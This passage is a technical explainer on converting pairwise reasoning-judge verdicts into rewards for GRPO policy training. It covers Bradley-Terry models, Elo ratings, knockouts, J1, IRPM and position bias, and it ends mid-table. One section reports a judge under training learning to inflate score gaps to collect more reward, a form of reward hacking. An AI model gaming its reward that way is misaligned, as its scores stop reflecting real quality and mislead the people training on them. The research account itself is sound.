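# Turning pairwise reasoning judges into rewards for policy optimization

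## Why a verdict between two responses is not yet a reward

In reinforcement learning, a system produces outputs, each output receives a score called the reward, and an optimization algorithm adjusts the system to make highly rewarded output more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after a model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. The model being trained, called the policy, writes one or more responses to each prompt, and every response needs a reward. If the prompt is a mathematics problem, a program can check the answer and supply the reward, but no such program exists for an essay or a piece of advice, so developers use another model to grade those.

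The grader may be a scalar reward model, which outputs one number for a response without written reasoning. It may be a pointwise judge, a language model that reads a prompt and one response, reasons in text and writes a score. Or it may be a pairwise judge, which reads a prompt and two responses, reasons in text and picks the better one. Many recent judges are pairwise, and they are good at this task. But their verdicts only compare two responses, and the algorithms that train the policy need a separate number for each response.

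Converting a judge's verdicts into numbers poorly can lose much of its accuracy. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a scalar reward model and a pairwise judge from the same small language model, using the same labelled pairs. The judge was far better at ranking pairs, but most of its advantage disappeared when each model supplied rewards for training a policy. The judge's reward for a response was the probability it assigned to that response beating a reference response, and the researchers blame this conversion for the loss. They call the experiment preliminary, though its result agrees with two earlier papers they cite.

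### How a pairwise judge learns

To train a pairwise judge, developers collect pairs of responses with a label that marks the better one. The judge reads a pair, writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict. It earns a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then makes the reasoning that led to correct verdicts more likely. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges this way in *J1*, using 22,000 pairs with synthetic labels. For mathematics problems, the response labelled worse had a wrong final answer.

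Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, describe this as the mainstream approach but point out that, with only two possible verdicts, a judge can often guess the right one without a sound reason. When they compared the judges' critiques with those of human annotators, 20 to 30% of the correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, and for one 7-billion-parameter judge the figure was 44%.

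The training label records only which response is better, not by how much, which matters when verdicts are converted into rewards. A judge receives the same reward of 1 for rejecting a much worse response as for picking the better of two nearly equal ones, so the training doesn't tie its verdict to the size of the difference.

Pairwise judges also suffer from position bias, meaning that their verdict can change when the two responses swap places. Whitehouse and colleagues trained on both orders of every pair to reduce it, but their 8-billion-parameter judge still changed its verdict on 37% of the pairs in one benchmark, and their 70-billion-parameter judge on 22%. Larger and newer models also show this bias. In *Tampered ML* (2026), where models choose between a piece of machine learning research and a version with a planted flaw, models often picked the sound original in one order but not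 in the other, and Claude Opus 4.6 showed one of the most visible effects. According to a survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the bias is strongest when the two responses are close in quality. This is a problem for policy training, where the responses come from one model answering one prompt and may well be close.

The usual way to detect a flipped verdict is to run the judge twice, once with the responses in each order. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges agreed with the reference label on 60 to 69% of the pairs where their verdict held in both orders. On the pairs where it flipped, the verdict from the original order agreed with the label 47 to 51% of the time, which is about chance. A single run on such a pair therefore provides almost no information, and the verdict alone does not show that it would flip.

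### What the policy optimizer needs

The policy optimizer in much of this work is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes a group of N responses to one prompt (64 in the DeepSeekMath experiments), and each response receives a reward. An older algorithm, PPO, trains an additional model to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO takes the average of the group as its baseline instead, and computes for each response i

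advantage(i) = (rᵢ − m) / s

where rᵢ is the reward of the response, m is the mean reward of the group and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage expresses how much better the response did than its group's baseline. GRPO assigns it to every token (word or piece of a word) in the response. A positive advantage makes those tokens more likely in future and a negative one makes them less likely, with a strength that grows with the size of the number.

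Suppose a policy writes four responses, A, B, C and D, and a scalar reward model scores them 8, 7, 4 and 1. The mean is 5. The squared distances from the mean are 9, 4, 1 and 16, which average 7.5, so the standard deviation is about 2.74.

| Response | Scalar score | Score minus mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 1.10 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 0.73 |
| C | 4 | −1 | −0.37 |
| D | 1 | −4 | −1.46 |

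Adding 100 to all four scores also raises the mean by 100, so each score's distance from the mean stays the same: (rᵢ + c) − (m + c) = rᵢ − m for any constant c. The standard deviation depends only on those distances, so it doesn't change either. Adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt therefore has no effect on GRPO's advantages. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number has no effect either, because the numerator and the standard deviation scale by the same factor. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on training visual agents, proves that both properties hold for each group separately, so one prompt's rewards could run from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 100 without affecting the advantages.

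Implementations calculate the standard deviation slightly differently. In a worked example in its course documentation, Hugging Face divides the sum of squares by N − 1, while the table above divides it by N. Dividing by N − 1 shrinks the four advantages to 0.95, 0.63, −0.32 and −1.26 but keeps their proportions.

Only the relative spacing of the rewards within the group survives all this, and GRPO can magnify very small gaps. Suppose four correct responses have equal rewards and one then receives a tiny penalty. By a formula in *ViRA*, the penalized response gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get 0.58 each, however small the penalty. If all four rewards are exactly equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in machine translation, where judges that scored translations one at a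 time often gave the top score to several of clearly different quality. They also stress the danger of ranking errors, since a reward that puts a worse response above a better one pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

Some researchers leave out the division by s. The advantages in the example are then 3, 2, −1 and −4. Adding a constant to every reward still leaves the advantages unchanged, but scaling the rewards now scales the advantages too.

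### How a scalar reward model gets its numbers

Scalar reward models also start from pairwise labels. They can supply a number per response because the conversion takes place during their training, by way of the Bradley-Terry model. That model dates from 1952 and originally served to rank competitors, such as sports teams, from the results of their matches. It gives each competitor i a strength rᵢ and sets the chance of a win at

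P(i beats j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)))

The right-hand form is the logistic function of the difference in strengths, so the probability depends only on that difference. If the scores of 8, 7, 4 and 1 are Bradley-Terry strengths, A beats B 73% of the time because the gap is 1, B beats C 95% of the time, and A beats D almost always.

The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the training procedure. Developers take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of a response into a single number. For each labelled pair, the model scores the chosen and rejected responses separately. The loss, which training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the labelled result. It is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.05 when the chosen response leads by 3 points and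 3.05 when it trails by 3. Training therefore raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. The adjustment is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly and very small when the chosen response already has a wide lead.

In reward modelling, a given response typically appears in only one comparison, which is too little data to estimate a separate strength for each response. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast this with a public ranking of chatbots that drew on 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models. A reward model can still be fitted because one network computes all the scores from features of the text, so a comparison between two responses also informs the scores of similar ones. Sun and colleagues prove that such a network can approximate the true rewards up to an additive constant, under certain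 assumptions about the rewards' smoothness. GRPO subtracts this constant if it is the same for all the responses to a prompt.

After training, the model scores each response alone, without reference to any opponent. The scores are therefore transitive, so if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A scores higher than C, even though the labels used to train the model may not be transitive. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists transitive preferences among the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model and adds that real data often violate them. Fitting the model must reduce any conflicting labels to a single set of scores before the policy receives its first reward.

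A pairwise judge compares responses that the policy has just generated, a few at a time. Any conversion of its verdicts into rewards therefore has to happen during training, not beforehand.

### What an order leaves open

A pairwise judge that never contradicted itself would rank the four responses A, B, C, D from best to worst. That order fits the scores 8, 7, 4 and 1, but it also fits 8, 3, 2 and 1, which give GRPO advantages of 1.67, −0.19, −0.56 and −0.93. B's advantage is 0.73 with the first scores and negative with the second, so the same verdicts don't determine whether the policy should write more responses like B or fewer.

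With only two responses, one verdict is enough to determine the advantages. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that dividing by the standard deviation then leaves only the sign of the difference between the scores. Scores of 8 and 7 give advantages of 1 and −1, and so do scores of 8 and 1. With three or more responses, the spacing between scores also affects the advantages, so someone has to choose that spacing.

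Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, because its purpose is to identify the good ones. Their argument is convincing when a developer wants to pick the best of several finished answers, but less so for GRPO with larger groups, as the two sets of scores for B show.

Taking the spacing from the judge's confidence, by using the probability of its verdict as the reward, lost most of the judge's lead in the *RRC* experiment. *RRC* reports that these probabilities often collapse once the judge has reasoned in text. It adds that confidence in a verdict does not necessarily measure how much better people would find the response.

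Researchers have since proposed several other conversions, and three questions are worth putting to each of them.

Judging every pair of responses to a single prompt in both orders takes 12 calls for four responses (6 pairs) and 240 calls for 16 responses (120 pairs). A scalar reward model would score those 16 responses in 16 quick passes without generating any text, whereas the pairwise judges in *J1* wrote about 500 tokens of reasoning per call.

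Any method that turns verdicts into rewards has to handle contradictory verdicts. A judge may reverse its verdict on two responses when their order is swapped. It may also produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and no set of scores can agree with all three verdicts.

In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues ask that a reward preserve the order of the responses and that the gap between two rewards reflect the gap in quality. Consistent verdicts give the order, but the size of the gaps depends on how the method turns verdicts into rewards. It might count a response's wins, estimate its strength, or record its result against one particular opponent. GRPO computes advantages from any of these rewards with the same formula, whether or not the gaps correspond to differences in quality.

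## J1 and judges that score one response at a time

The simplest way to score each response is to have the judge write a number. GRPO can use the scores directly as rewards, a group of N responses needs only N judge calls, and the preferences cannot form a cycle because each response has a single score. Training such a judge is harder because most preference data record which of two responses is better, and very little of it includes absolute scores. Whitehouse and colleagues trained Pointwise-J1, a pointwise judge, on pairwise labels alone.

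### How Pointwise-J1 learns to score

Pointwise-J1 uses the same 22,000 labelled pairs as the pairwise J1 judges. Each pair is split into two inputs, each with the prompt and one response, and the judge scores them in separate runs. Its instructions are to describe what a good response would contain, sketch an ideal answer where possible and compare the response with it. It then writes a score from 0 to 10, with at most one decimal place.

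Once both responses have scores, the program compares them and gives the judge a reward of 1 if the response labelled better has the higher score, and 0 otherwise. Whitehouse and colleagues call this distant supervision, because the label specifies which score should be higher but not what either score should be.

As in pairwise training, the reward doesn't depend on the size of the gap between the scores, so their spacing comes from how the underlying language model already uses a 0-to-10 scale. The reward also doesn't identify which score was wrong. If the better response gets 6 and the worse one gets 7, both runs earn 0, even if 6 was a fair score and only the 7 was too high.

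### The pairwise versions of J1

Whitehouse and colleagues trained three versions of the pairwise judge. The first only names the better response. The second scores both responses, and the higher score counts as its verdict. The third writes both scores and a verdict but is rewarded only for the verdict. With 8 billion parameters, all three were right on 85 to 86% of the pairs in RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. They differed more on FollowBenchEval, which tests whether responses obey several constraints at once. The verdict-only version scored 48.3%, the score-only version 46.3% and the combined version 41.0%.

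FollowBenchEval has only 205 pairs, and another J1 experiment suggests that gaps of this size can arise by chance. When the researchers added a negative reward for wrong verdicts, accuracy fell from 48.3% to 42.0% on FollowBenchEval but rose from 42.0% to 44.9% on JudgeBench, another small benchmark. In principle the change should have had no effect, since GRPO computes the same advantages from rewards of 1 and −1 as from 1 and 0. The accuracy results therefore give little reason to prefer any of the three pairwise versions over the others.

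Whitehouse and colleagues suggest using scores from the version of J1 that writes two scores to rank more than two responses. But this version scores response A alongside response B, and it might give A a different score alongside response C. Turning these scores into a single reward for A would still require combining its scores from several pairs.

To reduce position bias, the researchers tried a consistency reward, which gives the judge 1 only if it picks the better response in both orders. They tested it on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of 12,700 pairs of responses to questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics, science and programming. With this reward, the 8-billion-parameter judge changed its verdict on 28.7% of the pairs when their order was swapped, down from 36.8%, and the share it got right in both orders rose from 39.1% to 43.9%. Its accuracy in a single order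 barely changed, from 59.2% to 58.4%.

### Comparing pointwise and pairwise judges

A pointwise judge can't have position bias, because it scores each response separately, but it can give two responses the same score. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore compare the pairwise judge's flipped verdicts with the pointwise judge's ties. The table shows their results on PPE Correctness, where 8B and 70B stand for 8 and 70 billion parameters. The last column is 100% minus the other two.

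| J1 judge | Consistently right | Flips or ties | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B pairwise, trained on both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% | 24.1% |
| 8B pairwise, consistency reward | 43.9% | 28.7% | 27.4% |
| 8B pointwise | 53.8% | 9.4% | 36.8% |
| 70B pairwise, trained on both orders | 61.2% | 21.9% | 16.9% |
| 70B pointwise | 65.0% | 13.7% | 21.3% |

The pointwise judge leads by about 10 points at 8B and 4 points at 70B. But this comparison puts the pairwise judge at a disadvantage, because a pair that it gets right in only one order counts as a failure, even though a single run on that pair would be right half the time.

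On this benchmark, the two kinds of judge are about equally accurate if flips and ties each count as half correct. At 70B, the pointwise judge reaches 71.9% and the pairwise judge 72.2%. Half credit is a fair measure for the pairwise judge, whose accuracy was 72.9% and 72.3% in the two single orders. At 8B, the pointwise judge reaches 58.5% and the pairwise judge with the consistency reward 58.3%.

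The pairwise and pointwise judges make different mistakes, though, and that matters for training a policy. If a developer runs the 70B pairwise judge in both orders and treats a changed verdict as a tie, it ranks the worse response higher on about 17% of pairs, compared with about 21% for the pointwise judge. Both make two calls per pair. The pairwise judge leaves more pairs undecided but makes fewer ranking errors, which are more harmful than ties.

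On JudgeBench's 350 difficult pairs, the 8B pointwise judge was consistently right 57.7% of the time, against 45.4% for the best 8B pairwise judge, but at 70B both scored 60.0%. Part of the pointwise lead also existed before J1's training. On PPE Correctness, the original 8B Llama model was consistently right on 42.9% of pairs when it scored responses separately and on 30.2% when it compared them.

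Pointwise-J1 writes about 300 to 400 tokens of reasoning per call, while most of the pairwise judges write around 500, because it has no comparison to discuss. The pairwise judge that writes scores mostly uses a few values, with wide gaps between the better and the worse response. Pointwise-J1's scores are more spread out, and the gaps are smaller. The researchers attribute the difference in scoring to the pairwise judge seeing both responses at once.

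GRPO rescales small gaps between scores, so they aren't a problem in themselves, but they become one when a judge's scores vary from run to run. If two responses deserve scores half a point apart but repeated scores for the same response vary by a full point, scoring each response once will often put them in the wrong order. A pointwise judge is consistent in that position can't affect its scores, but those scores can still vary between runs.

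### What a tie does to the policy, and how averaging helps

The four responses in the earlier example have scores of 8, 7, 4 and 1, but a pointwise judge might give B an 8 as well.

| Response | Score | Advantage | Score with tie | Advantage with tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1.10 | 8 | 0.93 |
| B | 7 | 0.73 | 8 | 0.93 |
| C | 4 | −0.37 | 4 | −0.42 |
| D | 1 | −1.46 | 1 | −1.44 |

The tie hardly affects C and D, but A and B now have the same advantage, so the policy no longer learns that A is better than B. A ranking error would do more harm. If the judge had given A 7 and B 8, the advantages would have been 0.73 for A and 1.10 for B, and the policy would have learned to favour B, the weaker response.

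How much a tie weakens the training signal depends on the rest of the group. In a group of two, the policy learns nothing from the prompt if the responses tie. Ties may also become more common as the policy improves and more of its responses deserve high scores. ArenaRL, which introduces a tournament method covered in a later section, claims that pointwise scores bunch together.

Averaging several sampled scores for each response breaks most ties, because two averages are rarely equal. When Whitehouse and colleagues averaged 32 scores per response, the 70B pointwise judge's accuracy on PPE Correctness rose from 65.0% to 74.8%. Most of that gain comes from removing ties, which count as errors in the 65.0% figure. Breaking the ties at random would already raise accuracy to 71.9%, so better ordering accounts for about 3 points of the gain. The pairwise judge gained less from a majority vote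 over 32 verdicts, with accuracy rising from 72.9% to 73.7%.

Averaging helped even more on PPE Preference, a set of 10,200 pairs voted on by users of a public chatbot comparison site. It raised the 70B pointwise judge from 50.6% to 65.1%, slightly below the 66.3% that the pairwise judge reached with a single verdict. Human preferences between chatbot answers may be harder to recover from separate scores than differences in correctness.

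Averaging can also create small gaps between the scores of equally good responses, which GRPO then magnifies. Suppose four equally good responses get average scores of 7.9, 8.0, 8.0 and 8.1. GRPO turns these into advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, whereas a score of 8 for all four would have left the policy unchanged. With more samples, the gaps are more likely to reflect a real difference in the judge's scores, but each extra sample adds N calls per prompt.

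The July 2025 version of J1 trains its pairwise and pointwise judges separately and tests them only on labelled pairs, without using them to train a policy. Another J1 judge, J1-Qwen-32B-MultiTask, combines both kinds of training. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that it averages 81.8% accuracy on four benchmarks, 2.6 points above a purely pairwise judge built on the same model. A judge that both compares and scores responses can contradict itself, for instance by preferring A in a comparison but giving B the higher score. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by rewarding agreement between the judge's comparisons and its scores.

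### IRPM: comparing groups of scores

Song and colleagues also train a pointwise judge on pairwise labels, but they treat each score as one draw from a range of scores that the judge might have given. For every labelled pair, their judge writes four critiques with scores for the better response and another four for the worse one. Each of these eight scores then earns its own reward by comparison with the average of the four scores on the other side:

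- a score s for the better response earns +1 if s > (mean score of the worse response) + δ, and −1 otherwise;
- a score s for the worse response earns +1 if s < (mean score of the better response) − δ, and −1 otherwise.

The margin δ can be zero. GRPO then computes advantages within each set of four separately.

Suppose δ is zero, the better response gets scores of 8, 7, 6 and 5, and the worse one gets 7, 5, 4 and 4. The means are 6.5 and 5. Three of the better response's scores are above 5 and get a reward of +1, while its score of 5 gets −1. Three of the worse response's scores are below 6.5 and get +1, while its 7 gets −1. Training makes the critiques behind the two scores with a reward of −1 less likely. Pointwise-J1 uses a single pair of scores, which might have matched the better response's 5 with the worse one's 7 and shown that the ranking was wrong, but not which score was at fault.

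The margin also gives the judge some information about how much better one response is, which an ordinary pairwise label leaves out. Annotators had marked how strongly they preferred one response in each training pair. Song and colleagues set δ to 0 when the preferred response was marked "better" and to 1 when it was marked "much better", so the judge must score a "much better" response more than one point above the other. This raised an 8B judge's average accuracy on two benchmarks from 72.9% to 74.0%.

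They removed pairs with only a slight preference because training on the full data lowered accuracy to 70.7%. The judge therefore learned from clear differences, but in policy training it has to score responses from one model, which may be close in quality.

#### Why a softer reward failed

Besides rewarding a score only for being on the right side of an average, Song and colleagues tried a more gradual reward based on the Bradley-Terry formula. It takes the difference between a score and each score on the other side, converts each difference into a probability with the logistic function and averages the probabilities. Training with this reward collapsed as the judge's scores for the same response spread further apart.

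The logistic function explains part of the failure. A lead of 4 points gives a reward of 0.982 and a lead of 5 points gives 0.993, so the judge can always get slightly more reward by exaggerating the lead, even when the order is already right. GRPO then magnifies the difference. If the judge scores the worse response 4 every time and the better one 8, 8, 8 and 9, the 9 has an advantage of 1.73 and each 8 has −0.58. The judge is the policy being trained here, so it learns to write 9 instead of 8. With the simpler rule, all four scores receive +1, so the advantages are zero and training no longer favors the larger lead.

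Song and colleagues also tested other rewards. Rewarding each score by the share of opposing scores it beat made training noisier, because each reward depended on individual samples. Requiring a score to clear a confidence interval around the mean of the opposing scores made positive rewards too rare. Comparing each score with the opposing mean or median worked best.

#### How well the IRPM judge performs

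To compare several kinds of judge fairly, Song and colleagues trained each one from the same language model, Qwen3-32B, on the same 21,000 pairs. The table gives their accuracy on JudgeBench and on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge detects subtle errors and ignores differences in style.

| Judge or model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model (Bradley-Terry) | 74.3% | 68.9% | 71.6% |
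| Pairwise judge | 84.3% | 71.1% | 77.7% |
| IRPM pointwise judge | 79.6% | 74.6% | 77.1% |

On average, the pointwise judge nearly matches the pairwise judge and clearly beats the scalar reward model, though it does noticeably worse on RM-Bench. With the same number of samples in training, the 8B pairwise judge led the 8B pointwise judge by 0.9 to 1.9 points. An 8B version of the IRPM judge that wrote only scores averaged 71.6% on these benchmarks instead of 74.0%, so written reasoning accounts for part of the judge's accuracy.

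The 32B judge gave equal scores to 8.2% of pairs across four benchmarks. Averaging two scores per response cut this to 2.3%, and averaging eight cut it to 0.47%. Accuracy rose from 77.2% with one score to 79.6% with two and 81.4% with eight, close to the 81.8% of J1-Qwen-32B-MultiTask. Song and colleagues counted each tie as half right, so the gain came from the averaged scores ordering the responses better rather than from breaking ties at random.

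Unlike the J1 paper, *IRPM* also tests its judge as a source of rewards. It trains a Qwen2.5-7B policy on questions from the WebInstruct dataset and measures accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice test. With one IRPM score per response, accuracy rose from 47.9% to 54.0%. This was better than training with a 27B scalar reward model or with RRM-32B, a pairwise judge that needed 32 comparisons where IRPM needed 8 scores. Averaging four scores per response raised accuracy to 56.6%, enough to surpass training with RM-R1, another pairwise judge.

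These results show that pointwise scores can train a policy well, but they don't isolate the effect of scoring one response at a time, because the scalar reward model and RRM had different training data from the IRPM judge. The test questions also have definite answers, so a judge can often separate responses by checking whether they are correct. The results are weaker evidence for essays or advice, where several responses may be good and ties are more of a concern.

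The time savings are easier to interpret because Song and colleagues used the same base model, data and hardware for all the judges in this comparison.

| | Training the judge | Training the policy | Judge time per policy step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 21 hours | 38 hours | 133 seconds |
| RM-R1 (pairwise) | 60 hours | 108 hours | 560 seconds |
| IRPM (pointwise) | 82 hours | 47 hours | 210 seconds |

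The IRPM judge took longer to train than the pairwise judge but shortened policy training by 61 hours, so the total was 129 hours instead of 168. Reusing the judge to train more policies would save more time. The scalar reward model took only 59 hours in total.

### The same lesson from image generation

In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue for pointwise rewards in image generation and editing. Their judge first writes a checklist for the particular image, answers yes or no to each item, summarizes the answers and then gives a score. For an edited photograph, the checklist might include whether the requested object is there and whether the person's face is unchanged. The judge can therefore base its score on criteria that suit the image, without needing a second image to identify them.

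The judge first learned this procedure from about 48,000 annotated examples and was then trained with reinforcement learning on about 4,000 pairs. Bai and colleagues also began with a Bradley-Terry reward, which pushed the scores of preferred images up and those of rejected images down until they polarized. Their remedy resembles IRPM's. The judge scores each image eight times, and a score is rewarded if it clears the other image's mean score by a set margin. A wider gap earns no extra reward. Unlike Song and colleagues, they compute the advantages over all 16 scores together. Two groups working with different kinds of data had the same failure and fixed it in similar ways, so the failure is unlikely to be specific to one training setup.

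Most of the judge's improvement came from training on the annotated examples. On one image generation benchmark, that stage raised accuracy from 58.9% to 70.1%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 71.2%. Reinforcement learning added more on an image editing benchmark, where it raised accuracy from 53.0% to 58.2%. The image generation figures leave out ties, so they overstate how often the judge can tell which of two images is better.

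The judge improved every image generation model that Bai and colleagues trained with it as a reward. On an editing model, it did about as well as EditScore, a pointwise judge with eight times as many parameters. By training step 300, the spread of rewards within a group had shrunk by 14.9% with their judge and by 50.5% with EditScore. A wider spread can help distinguish responses late in training, when the images are better, but it doesn't show that the differences in reward are correct. Neither of the paper's direct comparisons between reward methods includes a pairwise judge, so its evidence for pointwise scoring comes only from pointwise judges.

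### Turning comparisons into scoring criteria

Comparisons can also help a pointwise judge by supplying criteria for it to use. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, start with a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. During training, a language model compares responses from the current policy with responses from an earlier version and turns any differences that the list doesn't cover into new criteria. Another model then checks each response against the full list, and the weighted share of criteria it meets becomes its reward. The new criteria can separate responses that a fixed list would score equally. In one example, two answers about testing for carbon dioxide both earn full marks under the fixed list for mentioning limewater, although one adds an irrelevant detail.

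On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the resulting policy won 55.0% of the time. The win rate was 46.4% with the original human-written criteria alone, 48.1% when the new criteria came from single responses, and 42.2% when a judge rated each response without criteria. Longer answers account for part of these gains. After correcting for length, the new method's win rate was 30.4%, against 28.0% with the original criteria. The policy trained on ratings without criteria fell to 26.9%, from 28.2% before training.

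## Reward Reasoning Models with Elo ratings and knockout tournaments

In *Reward Reasoning Models*, Guo, Chi and colleagues (2025) used a judge that compares responses in pairs, and they converted its verdicts in two ways. They ran knockout tournaments to pick the best of several finished answers. To train a policy with GRPO, they computed an Elo rating for each response from the verdicts and used it as the reward.

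### How the judge works

The Reward Reasoning Model (RRM) reads a prompt and exactly two responses, reasons in text, and then names the better one. Its instructions forbid it to call both responses good or both bad, so it can't declare a tie. Training used GRPO, with a reward of +1 for picking the correct response and −1 for picking the other.

The two released judges have 7 and 32 billion parameters. Both started from distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, which already reasoned at length before answering. The conference slides *Reward Reasoning Model* present the varying length of this reasoning as an advantage because the judge reasons longer about harder pairs. It wrote an average of 848 tokens for the reasoning pairs in RewardBench and 320 for the safety pairs. Longer reasoning also uses more compute per judge call, so the number of calls needed to turn pairwise judgments into rewards matters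 a great deal.

The ban on ties affects both conversions. When two responses are equally good, the judge must still pick one, and its choice may depend on chance or on which response came first. Both conversions count that choice as an ordinary win.

### How Elo ratings work

Arpad Elo devised his system to estimate chess players' strength from their results. Every player starts with the same rating, and each match changes both players' ratings. Here the players are the responses to one prompt, and a match is one comparison by the judge.

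Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, give the two formulas. Before a match between A and B, the expected score of A is

expected(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

where R(A) and R(B) are the current ratings. After the match, the rating of A becomes

new R(A) = R(A) + K × (S(A) − expected(A))

where S(A) is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost. The rating of B moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. K, known as the K-factor, limits how far one match can move a rating. Chess commonly uses 32 for novices and 16 for experienced players.

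Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, and a 400-point lead gives 0.91, or odds of 10 to 1. Elo uses the same logistic curve as the Bradley-Terry model but in different units, with a gap of 1 in Bradley-Terry strength equal to about 174 Elo points.

Suppose the four responses from the earlier example all start at 1500, K is 32, and the judge consistently prefers A to B, B to C and C to D. The judge compares all six pairs:

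1. A beats B. Each had an expected score of 0.5, so A gains 16 points and B loses 16, leaving them at 1516 and 1484.
2. C beats D, with the same result.
3. A beats C. Both were at 1516, so A rises to 1532 and C returns to 1500.
4. B beats D. Both were at 1484, so B returns to 1500 and D falls to 1468.
5. A beats D. A was 64 points ahead and had an expected score of 0.59, so it gains only 13.1 points.
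6. B beats C. Both were at 1500, so B gains 16 points and C loses 16.

The table compares the final ratings with those from processing the same six matches, with the same verdicts, in a different order: B–C, B–D, A–B, A–C, A–D, C–D.

| Response | Rating, first order | Advantage | Rating, second order | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1545.1 | 1.33 | 1545.7 | 1.36 |
| B | 1516.0 | 0.47 | 1513.8 | 0.41 |
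| C | 1484.0 | −0.47 | 1485.6 | −0.43 |
| D | 1454.9 | −1.33 | 1454.8 | −1.34 |

The order changes the ratings slightly but not the ranking. B ends lower in the second order because it lost to A after winning twice, when its higher rating meant a loss subtracted more points.

With so few matches, the ratings stay close to 1500 and the expected scores stay close to 0.5. Each win therefore adds roughly 16 points and each loss subtracts roughly 16, so the ratings mostly reflect wins minus losses. In this example, using wins minus losses as the reward would give advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, almost the same as those from Elo.

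The gaps between these ratings are a poor measure of the gaps in quality. Scores of 8, 7, 4 and 1 lead to the same Elo ratings as scores of 8, 3, 2 and 1, so B gets an advantage of 0.4 to 0.5 in both cases. Repeating matches could help if the judge's verdicts varied more often on close pairs, but if the judge always prefers A to B, repetition doesn't show how close they are.

Elo ratings only have meaning relative to each other, so *The Token Games* (2026), which rates language models through puzzle duels, sets one model's rating at 1000. A constant like this has no effect on GRPO, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean.

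The scale of 400 also has no effect under GRPO if K changes in proportion to it. Ju, Hei and colleagues (2024), in *ELO-Rated Sequence Rewards*, used Elo ratings as rewards for programs learning to play Atari games. Each "player" was a recorded playthrough, and fixed rules, based mainly on the game score, decided which of two playthroughs was better. A large scale made training unstable and a small one slowed it down. The researchers kept K at 4% of the scale, so changing the scale stretched or shrank all the ratings together. GRPO would cancel that change when it divides by the standard deviation. The ratio of K to the scale still matters, because it determines how quickly the ratings move apart.

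### Why the order of matches matters

The order of matches has a clearer effect when verdicts conflict. Suppose the judge compares A and B twice, and position bias makes each of them win once. If A wins first, the ratings become 1516 for A and 1484 for B. B's expected score in the second match is then 0.454, so its win earns 17.5 points, and B finishes at 1501.5 and A at 1498.5. If B wins first, A finishes 3 points ahead.

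Each response has one win and one loss, so the 3-point gap comes entirely from the order. In a group of two, GRPO would turn that gap into advantages of 1 and −1. The effect is smaller in a larger group with a wider spread of ratings. With the spread in the table above, a 3-point gap becomes a difference of less than 0.1 in advantage.

Boubdir and colleagues simulated 1,000 matches between a pair of language models, shuffled the results into different orders and recalculated the ratings each time. A single order gave stable ratings when one model won at least 60% of the matches. When the two were nearly equal, the ratings often crossed, and a larger K made this worse. In one three-model simulation, A had a 51% chance of beating B, but a single pass with K at 16 rated B about 41 points higher. Averaging the ratings over 100 shuffled orders put A ahead by 7 points.

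This remedy suits policy training because shuffling reuses the existing verdicts, adding a little arithmetic but no judge calls. In the example with one win each, averaging over the two possible orders gives A and B equal ratings.

Another remedy is to fit all the ratings at once, so that match order doesn't affect them. In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rank 47 language models from more than 20,000 votes by researchers. They fit a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes because they consider it more robust than updating Elo ratings one match at a time. *LLMEval* (2023) also reports that Elo ratings depend on match order and fluctuate when some verdicts are wrong, and it recommends looking for other rating systems.

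In describing their policy training, Guo and colleagues specify the Elo system but not the K-factor, the order of the matches or whether they average ratings over several orders. Anyone reproducing the method has to choose these, and the choices can change the rewards even if every verdict stays the same.

### How a knockout works

In a knockout tournament, the judge compares responses in pairs, drops the losers, and pairs the winners again until one response is left. With four responses, the judge might compare A with D and B with C in the first round. If A and B win, it compares them in the final to choose the best response. This takes three comparisons, while a round robin takes six.

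C and D each lost their only match, so the tournament provides no evidence about which of them is better. The runner-up also depends on the draw. If A meets B in the first round and C meets D, A and C reach the final. B is the second-best response but is eliminated in the same round as D, the worst.

This makes a simple knockout a poor source of rewards for a whole group. One could count the matches each response wins and use that as its reward:

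| Response | Wins, A–D and B–C first | Advantage | Wins, A–B and C–D first | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.51 | 2 | 1.51 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.90 |
| C | 0 | −0.90 | 1 | 0.30 |
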